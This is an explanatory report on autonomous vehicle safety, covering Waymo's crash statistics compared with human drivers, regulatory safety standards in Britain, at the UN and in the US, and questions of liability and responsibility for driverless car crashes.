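Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by 28 August 2026, according to *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026). In January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him. The third appears to be a crash in Dallas in August 2026, after the mileage count ended.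 Two fatal crashes therefore occurred within the 271.3 million miles counted.

| | Fatal crashes | Miles | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 2 | 271.3 million | 0.74 | 0.09 to 2.7 |
| Human drivers, 2021–2024 | 4,895 | 222 billion | 2.2 | 2.1 to 2.3 |

Waymo's fatal crash rate is a third of the human rate, but its uncertainty interval includes the human rate, so the evidence favours Waymo but does not yet rule out chance. At the human rate, Waymo would be expected to have about six fatal crashes, and the probability of two or fewer would be about 6 per cent.

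A rate that includes the third fatal crash must also include the miles driven over the summer. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have reached about 305 million miles by late August, which gives a rate of about 1.0 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.9. Waymo could reach about 400 million miles early in 2027. If it had no fourth fatal crash before then, the top of the interval would fall just below the human rate.

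Other drivers started the two earlier crashes, so counting only crashes that Waymo caused would give it none so far. The human count would have to be reduced in the same way. If human drivers caused half of the fatal crashes they were involved in (an assumption for illustration), Waymo would be expected to have caused three at the human rate, with a 5 per cent chance of none. Counting by fault would therefore leave the evidence about as strong as before.

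The results for serious injuries are much clearer, with about 3 crashes observed and 58 expected, a reduction of 95 per cent. Waymo's three crashes in this category presumably include its two fatal ones, whereas roughly one in ten such crashes among human drivers is fatal. Three crashes are too few to show that Waymo prevents serious injuries better than deaths, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95 per cent.

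### Objections to Waymo's record

Waymo supplies the mileage in all of these per-mile comparisons and writes the crash descriptions that IIHS used, so critics reasonably ask whether the company is evaluating itself. Waymo's 64 crashes would match the human rate only if its cars had driven fewer than 16 million miles, instead of the 50 million it reported. Waymo also gives trip data to a state regulator in California, where much of the driving took place. NHTSA can punish companies that fail to report crashes, and Waymo publishes the case numbers so that others can repeat its analysis.

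Biased descriptions are a more realistic worry. If Waymo's wording made crashes sound minor, IIHS researchers may have dismissed some that a person would have reported. Airbag counts are less prone to this bias because it is clear whether an airbag opened, and they show about the same reduction as injuries do.

Waymo's cars had nobody inside in 31 of the 64 crashes, which lowers their injury rate because there were fewer people to hurt. Jang found that this explained about 42 per cent of the difference between how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars caused an injury. Comparing airbag deployments also helps with this problem, because a car's airbags open whether or not it has a passenger. An empty car can still injure a cyclist. Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cancel it out.

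Another criticism is that the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that the comparison is with how people actually drive rather than how well they could. A stricter standard is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Such drivers would need an injury-crash rate 82 per cent below average to match Waymo's. The choice of standard matters more for deaths, since around 30 per cent of American road deaths involve a drunk driver. Removing that share from the human rate would lower the number of fatal crashes expected over Waymo's mileage from six to about four, and Waymo's actual count of two would then look unremarkable.

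Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive. Both comparisons partly correct for this by excluding freeways from the human figures, and Waymo's also matches districts. Neither matches the weather or the time of day. Waymo can withdraw its cars before a storm, as it did during the floods of May 2026, while many people still have to drive home. This probably has little effect on the totals, because only 5 per cent of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. Darkness may put Waymo at a disadvantage. It was dark in 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes and 27 per cent of the human ones, perhaps because taxis do more of their driving at night.

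The objection about easier roads is strongest for freeways, where Waymo has published no comparison with human drivers. It was carrying passengers on freeways in five markets, from the San Francisco Bay Area to Miami, before it suspended those rides in November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Its low crash rate on city streets is not evidence of how its cars handle a closed lane at 65 miles an hour.

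Crash counts also leave out incidents like those behind that suspension. Waymo stressed that its cars had caused no injuries or collisions when they entered construction zones on US 101. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a couple whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May and sped up while police chased it. One of them told his fiancée that they were going to die. Neither was hurt, and crash statistics would not distinguish their ride from a safe trip.

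A Waymo can also help cause a crash without touching anyone. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent one onto a freeway it was not cleared to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. A car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison because police records also omit drivers whose vehicles were never touched. The rule applies equally to Waymo and human drivers, but it favors a fleet whose typical mistake is to stop in the wrong place. The effect so far seems small, since Waymo's car was untouched in only two of the 78 serious crashes.

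### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

None of this evidence can be applied to other companies. In the IIHS study, Cruise's cars had 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported to the police, compared with 64 for Waymo, but IIHS lacked the mileage data to calculate Cruise's crash rate. California required operators to report some mileage, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used state filings to compare crash rates in San Francisco, though it covered only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo. A national reporting rule like California's would let researchers compare crash rates for every operator.

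Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and then none from August until at least the following March, according to Understanding AI. Tesla also blacked out nearly all the important details in its reports. Several months without an injury crash are hard to interpret without knowing how many miles the cars drove. Over a hypothetical 500,000 miles, a fleet that crashed at the human rate Waymo uses for Austin would have a 20 per cent chance of no injury crashes. Most of Tesla's rides in that period also had an employee on board, so even a complete record would not describe driverless operation.

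Zoox had ten crashes between 2021 and 2024 that IIHS thought a person might have reported. As far as the federal files show, a human driver was in the vehicle each time, so these crashes are not evidence about the driverless pods that now carry passengers in Las Vegas.

Baidu's reported 240 million driverless kilometres would be enough to estimate an injury rate about as precisely as Waymo could at 150 million miles. But outside researchers have no public Chinese file of individual crashes like NHTSA's, so they lack the crash counts needed to calculate that rate.

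## How safe is safe enough, and who answers for the driving

Whether a crash rate shows that an automated car drives well enough depends on what people choose to compare it with. Regulators, companies and their critics use at least four standards, which can lead to different conclusions about the same crash.

### Four standards for the Santa Monica crash

Crash statistics usually compare an automated car with the average driver, which includes drunk and distracted people. Waymo's model driver, NIEON, is a stricter standard because it is always sober and attentive, but it applies only once an emergency has begun. A careful and competent driver is a higher standard, because she also slows down or moves over beforehand if the surroundings give her reason to. The most demanding standard is the best that technology can do. A car falls short of it if any available design would have prevented the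 crash at a reasonable cost.

In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit a nine-year-old girl who had come out from behind an SUV.

| Standard | Question about the crash | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Would a typical driver have hit her at least as hard? | Probably yes, though nobody has published how fast people drive past that queue |
| Sober and attentive driver | Would an alert person already doing 17 have hit her at least as hard? | Yes, if Waymo's estimate of 14 miles an hour is right |
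| Careful and competent driver | Would a good driver have passed the queue more slowly? | Quite possibly, and federal investigators are still examining this |
| Best technology | Could an available design have avoided her? | Probably yes, since the same car at 15 might just have stopped in time |

Waymo does well on the first two questions and less well on the others. According to *Better Than Whom?*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, Koopman prefers the careful and competent driver as the benchmark. In the Santa Monica case, he cares less about the car's reaction time than about whether it was cautious enough for a chaotic school drop-off.

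A machine can be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose nine drivers in ten cause 0.5 crashes per million miles and the tenth causes 5.5. If they all drive the same distance, the average is 1. A machine that causes 0.9 is 10 per cent safer than average, but nearly twice as dangerous as nine of the ten drivers. It would prevent many crashes if it replaced the worst driver, but add some if it replaced any of the others.

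### Fewer injuries overall, more in one place

A machine can reduce total harm and still fail in situations that almost any careful person could handle. In a hypothetical example, human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance, 99 through ordinary mistakes and one in a road construction zone. Over the same distance, driverless cars injure nine people through ordinary mistakes and 11 in construction zones. Total injuries are 80 per cent lower with driverless cars, but injuries to road workers are 11 times as high.

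This could happen because people and machines tend to fail for different reasons. Many human crashes come from lapses of attention, which can occur anywhere. An ADS doesn't get distracted, but if its software misreads a certain arrangement of cones, every car in the fleet may make the same mistake.

California's regulator faced a milder version of this in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The Los Angeles Times noted in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) that the cars cause few significant injuries and their crash rate per million miles is falling. But the cars had kept entering construction zones after Waymo tried to correct the problem. According to CBS News, the DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

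The DMV's position is reasonable even if Waymo's average safety record is excellent. A motorist who has gone thirty years without a crash still may not drive through a closed lane, and a regulator need not wait for a worker to die before acting. But the ban may also cause injuries, because some of Waymo's passengers will now travel by freeway with human drivers, who may be more dangerous overall. Without a published comparison of Waymo and human drivers on freeways, nobody can tell whether the ban will prevent more injuries than it causes.

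### The careful and competent driver in British law

Under UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), passed in May, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The test does not require perfection, because the Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

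The transport secretary must consult a statement of safety principles when judging whether a vehicle is safe enough. The principles must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim prevents a government from approving cars that drive acceptably but make the roads more dangerous overall.

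The part of the Act that contains the test was not yet in force in June 2026. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle under it until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

The department published a draft statement in June 2026 with ten principles on matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and responding to the emergency services. One principle, under which vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", would rule out the construction-zone example above. Another is that the human data a developer uses for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, which would exclude the drunk drivers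 who make the average easier to beat.

The Department for Transport chose a safety standard "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act allowed a higher one. The department argued that nobody had defined a testable higher standard, and that going beyond international rules would delay the cars and their benefits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard unambitious for machines that never tire.

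The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met such a target. This is a good reason not to require crash statistics before authorisation, but a weaker reason to leave out a target that would apply once the fleets have grown.

Before the Act, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission put forward three options for the safety standard during their review: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which option to use. When a later government proposed the competent and careful driver, 56 per cent of respondents agreed and 39 per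 cent did not.

Part of the trouble is that there is no official definition of what such a driver does. The department commissioned six public workshops, where people usually described careful driving as a set of behaviours and seldom mentioned crash rates. One participant suggested using the advanced driving test. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark for lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

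The British department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver in tests, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. That assumption works fairly well for people. An examiner who watches a learner for 40 minutes can assume that someone who gives way to pedestrians also knows what a flare or a police cordon means. A machine may give way perfectly without having learned what either of those means, so its test has to cover much more.

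*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises existing simulated tests for concentrating on collision avoidance. It proposes assessing a wider range of driving behaviour, in single scenarios and across many, and continuing to assess it once the cars are on the road. This would catch more failures, including some that nobody had thought to test for.

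### The UN rules and American federal law

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It requires them to avoid collisions at least as well as a "competent and careful" human could.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft quoted by the British government uses the same benchmark, requiring a driverless system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must support that claim with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system, and must keep monitoring their cars' performance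 and record safety data (UN News, 2026).

Accounts differ on when the new rules take effect. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported a date about a month after adoption, while the British government expected early 2027. The later date seems more likely for the regulation that European countries and Britain would apply, since UN vehicle regulations normally take at least six months to take effect. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they do not definitively validate the technology.

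American federal law has no equivalent test of driving. NHTSA sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. An ADS does not need the agency's approval before it carries passengers, but the agency can order a recall if it later finds an unreasonable risk to safety. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have created a national framework, but the Senate never voted on it.

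The American approach lets companies start sooner and relies on regulators to notice problems afterwards. The British and UN approach requires evidence of safety before companies start, so it depends on the quality of the tests.

### A test of the benchmark drivers

Regulation 157 offers two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. Officials can use them to decide whether a human could have prevented a collision, and therefore whether an automated car should have. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) checked the models against real drivers.

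Olleja and colleagues used recordings of 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in sharply, taken from an American project that monitored more than 3,000 volunteer drivers. They removed the driver's braking from each recording, kept her car at a constant speed, and used each model to determine when to brake.

The simpler model begins to react when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. After a fixed delay of 1.15 seconds, it brakes hard if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding. The other model predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the risk.

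| Result in the 38 near-crashes | Fixed-delay model | Path-predicting model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashed | 3 | 0 |

Without any braking, 24 of the events would have ended in a crash, so the fixed-delay model failed in an eighth of the dangerous ones. Its three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly. A calculation shows why. By the time the model brakes, a car drifting across at speed s has moved

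0.375 + 1.15 × s metres

from the middle of its lane. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8, which leaves 0.85 metres between the car's side and the line. At a sideways speed of 0.5 metres a second, the car is only 10 centimetres over the line when the model brakes. At 1.5 metres a second, it is already 1.25 metres over. People respond sooner when a car swerves towards them, but the model's delay never changes.

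The path-predicting model has the opposite fault. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. If officials relied on it, they might fail an ADS for not preventing a crash that no human would have prevented.

The human drivers had all avoided a crash, mainly because Olleja and colleagues were studying near-crashes. This selection probably doesn't explain the slow model's failures, since only three of the 685 initial events were crashes. A more serious limit is the small sample of 38 events, all on fairly straight roads. The study also excluded drivers who had steered to safety, because the models can only brake.

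The results still show that a model can be called "competent and careful" in a regulation without being so. A model that brakes later than ordinary volunteers sets a lower standard than Regulation 157 describes. Neither model covers pedestrians, so even an improved version would not help judge the Santa Monica crash.

### The case for early deployment

If automated cars must meet a high safety standard before they are allowed on the road, people may go on dying in ordinary crashes while engineers try to meet it. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how waiting would affect the number of deaths. They simulated many possible futures for American roads and compared allowing automated cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

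Introducing self-driving cars early nearly always saved more lives in the first years than waiting did, and waiting never saved more in the long run. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades. Early cars prevent some deaths immediately, and experience with them helps engineers improve later ones.

A public backlash could reverse this result. Suppose early cars do a tenth of American driving and are 10 per cent safer. With 40,000 road deaths a year, they would save 400 lives a year, or 2,000 over five years. Later cars that are 80 per cent safer would save 3,200 a year on the same share of driving. If a notorious crash by an early car delayed the later ones by seven and a half months, as many people would die because of the delay as the early cars had saved in five years. One crash can end a company's service, as happened to Cruise after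 the dragging in San Francisco, although Waymo continued to expand.

Regulators would also have trouble telling whether a car was 10 per cent safer. If its death rate were exactly 10 per cent below the human rate, the difference would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only after enough driving for humans to have caused about 270 deaths. At RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 25 billion miles. Injury crashes are common enough to show a 10 per cent difference after roughly 70 million miles on Waymo's streets, but only if researchers know the human rate to within a few per cent, and they currently disagree about it by much more than that.

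Kalra and Groves make a strong case against waiting for near perfection, but they do not show that a 10 per cent improvement is the right threshold, especially if it is unevenly spread. Drivers could become safer by putting pedestrians in more danger without their consent.

### Whether people should stop driving

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University, took the safety argument further in *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017). Their reasoning is roughly:

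1. It is wrong to expose other people to serious risk when a safer alternative is available.
2. Once driverless cars endanger others less than human drivers do, anyone who drives herself exposes others to unnecessary risk.
3. Therefore human driving should then be illegal.

They also hold that selling driverless cars is unethical until the cars reach that point. Their title refers to the idea that people would want a machine that drove as badly as a human off the road, as they do a drunk driver.

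The argument concerns risk to other people, so a driver cannot answer it by saying she accepts the danger. If Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists are right, premise 2 may already be true of the average driver on the city streets where the company operates.

However, it may be false of many individual drivers. In the earlier example, nine drivers in ten were safer than the machine, even though the machine was safer than average. A ban would be fair to those drivers only if the machine were safer than they are. Until then, Sparrow and Howard's reasoning supports taking the worst drivers off the road. This is easier to justify now that some of them could take a driverless taxi instead.

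Premise 1 is also stricter than most societies are. People may drive for pleasure, or buy a heavy SUV when a small car would do, although both add some risk for others. Sparrow and Howard can reply that there is a limit, since the law forbids drink-driving. That limit depends on how large the extra risk is, and automatic braking could reduce that risk by making human drivers safer too.

A total ban on human driving would also leave a city dependent on a few companies' software. When Apollo Go's cars stopped in Wuhan and Waymo's stalled in San Francisco, people could still drive themselves. Any ban would need some provision for such stoppages.

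### Why people demand more of machines

Most people want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers before accepting them. Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed about 500 residents of Tianjin, China, and concluded in 2019 that self-driving cars would need to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

In three experiments with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found two reasons why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average human driver. People generally distrust decisions made by algorithms. Most also consider themselves better drivers than average, so a car that is merely safer than average seems less safe to them than driving themselves. Both attitudes proved hard to change.

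The second attitude is partly justified. A small number of drivers cause a large share of crashes, so most drivers can have a crash rate below the average. But half of all drivers must be worse than the median driver, and far fewer than half admit in surveys that they are.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues found another cause in experiments published in 2025. When participants considered a crash in which somebody else was at fault and the innocent vehicle was automated, they paid more attention to that vehicle, imagined ways it could have avoided the crash, and then considered its maker more liable. The same reaction may explain some of the attention given to crashes that other drivers caused.

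In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported that participants blamed the human more than the automated system when the two shared control and both made mistakes. A company that sells Level 2 cars may therefore escape blame that would fall on a driverless taxi company.

There are also good reasons to hold a machine to a higher standard than the average driver. Passengers give up control of the car, pedestrians have no control over it, and one software error can put a whole fleet at risk. But these reasons don't show that the standard should be four or five times as high.

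### The responsibility gap

Even a very safe fleet will eventually kill someone through a mistake. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher, argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody might then deserve the blame:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Nobody can predict or control a machine well enough once it learns from experience and changes how it acts.
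3. Therefore nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up these machines or accept the gap.

Premise 2 conflates predicting a particular error with predicting that errors of that kind will occur. A car company's engineers can predict that its software will sometimes misjudge cyclists, even though nobody at the company can predict which cyclist it will misjudge or when. The engineers can test for such errors, limit where the cars drive, and watch for early signs of trouble. Someone who keeps a dangerous dog is responsible on similar grounds, although she cannot predict whom it will bite.

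The best-documented failures of driverless cars also depended heavily on people's decisions. Cruise's engineers designed the pull-over maneuver in which a car dragged a woman along a street, and Waymo's engineers designed software that could prompt its cars to drive on from a stopped school bus. Matthias's argument would better fit a failure that arose inside a trained network and that no reasonable test would have revealed.

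Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because people can adapt the ways they already hold one another to account. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggested in 2015 that users of automated cars could share responsibility for the risk they jointly create, and pay for it through a tax or compulsory insurance. The tax or insurance would compensate victims without anyone having to find a culprit.

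Compensation does not meet every demand, though. John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people who have suffered a wrong often want to find someone who deserves punishment. There may be no such person when hundreds of engineers have each made a small and reasonable choice. Danaher called this a retribution gap, and it is harder to close than a gap in compensation. Punishing a junior engineer to satisfy the public would be worse than leaving the gap open.

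Uber's decisions contributed to the death in Tempe, but in 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Who takes over the driver's legal duties

Britain's Act assigns responsibility in advance. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer, which has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle able to pass the self-driving test. If no one on board is in charge of the vehicle, a licensed operator will also be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey.

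An authorised vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if a person were controlling it. Officials must assume that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind, so they don't have to decide what a computer intended. The transport secretary can then order the entity responsible for the vehicle to prevent similar infractions, compensate the people affected or pay a penalty, and can suspend the vehicle's authorisation. A person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself does not commit an offence through the way it drives.

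The entity avoids these orders and penalties if the operator's breach of its licensing duties "wholly caused" the infraction. That might be hard to show in a case like the one in Austin, where a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus was not loading. The assistant made the mistake, but the software had needed help to tell whether the bus was loading.

The Act reserves prison for people who mislead the regulator. Anyone who gives false safety information, or withholds or destroys safety information, faces up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if someone then dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident the information would have warned about. Senior managers who agree to the original deception also commit the offence. This partly answers Danaher, because a person who hides a known danger deserves blame in a way that an engineer who makes an honest mistake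 does not.

American prosecutors reached a similar result with Cruise. In 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for the report, not for the driving.

For victims, the main question is what they have to prove. In Britain, a separate 2018 law requires the insurer to pay the victim first when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An American victim may have to sue under product liability law, which often means proving that the design was defective and that a reasonable alternative existed. Proving this about a trained network with millions of adjustable numbers could require expensive experts and access to the company's software.

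Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have proposed a simpler rule. A "computer driver" would owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would pay if it breached that duty. A court would compare the car's driving with a reasonable person's and would not examine the car's code. If a human would be negligent for driving into a closed construction zone, so would the computer driver.

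Courts already disregard a human driver's good record when deciding whether she ran a red light, which answers manufacturers who might object that the rule doesn't count the crashes their cars prevent. A fleet that crashes less will also face fewer claims. But because the rule requires only reasonable human driving, it gives a company no reason to use a machine's faster reactions when a human could not have stopped in time. Product liability would still be useful in those cases.

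Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when deciding who has broken a traffic law. This works well when a taxi company owns the cars and controls the software. It would work less well for privately owned driverless cars if buyers could be ticketed for errors in software they cannot inspect or change. The rule also doesn't settle who pays for injuries.

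California holds the manufacturer responsible for correcting a driverless car's behaviour after a traffic violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Until July 2026, the state's police could ticket only human drivers for moving violations, so officers in San Bruno who saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn had nobody to cite. Under the new rules, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the DMV reviews the incident.

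The officer can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers, hand it to a company representative or mail it. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the manufacturer to forward it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving put people in danger. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit. The memo sets no fine for the violation itself, but an ordinary traffic fine would matter little to a company with thousands of taxis. Losing access to freeways, by contrast, has already reduced Waymo's service.
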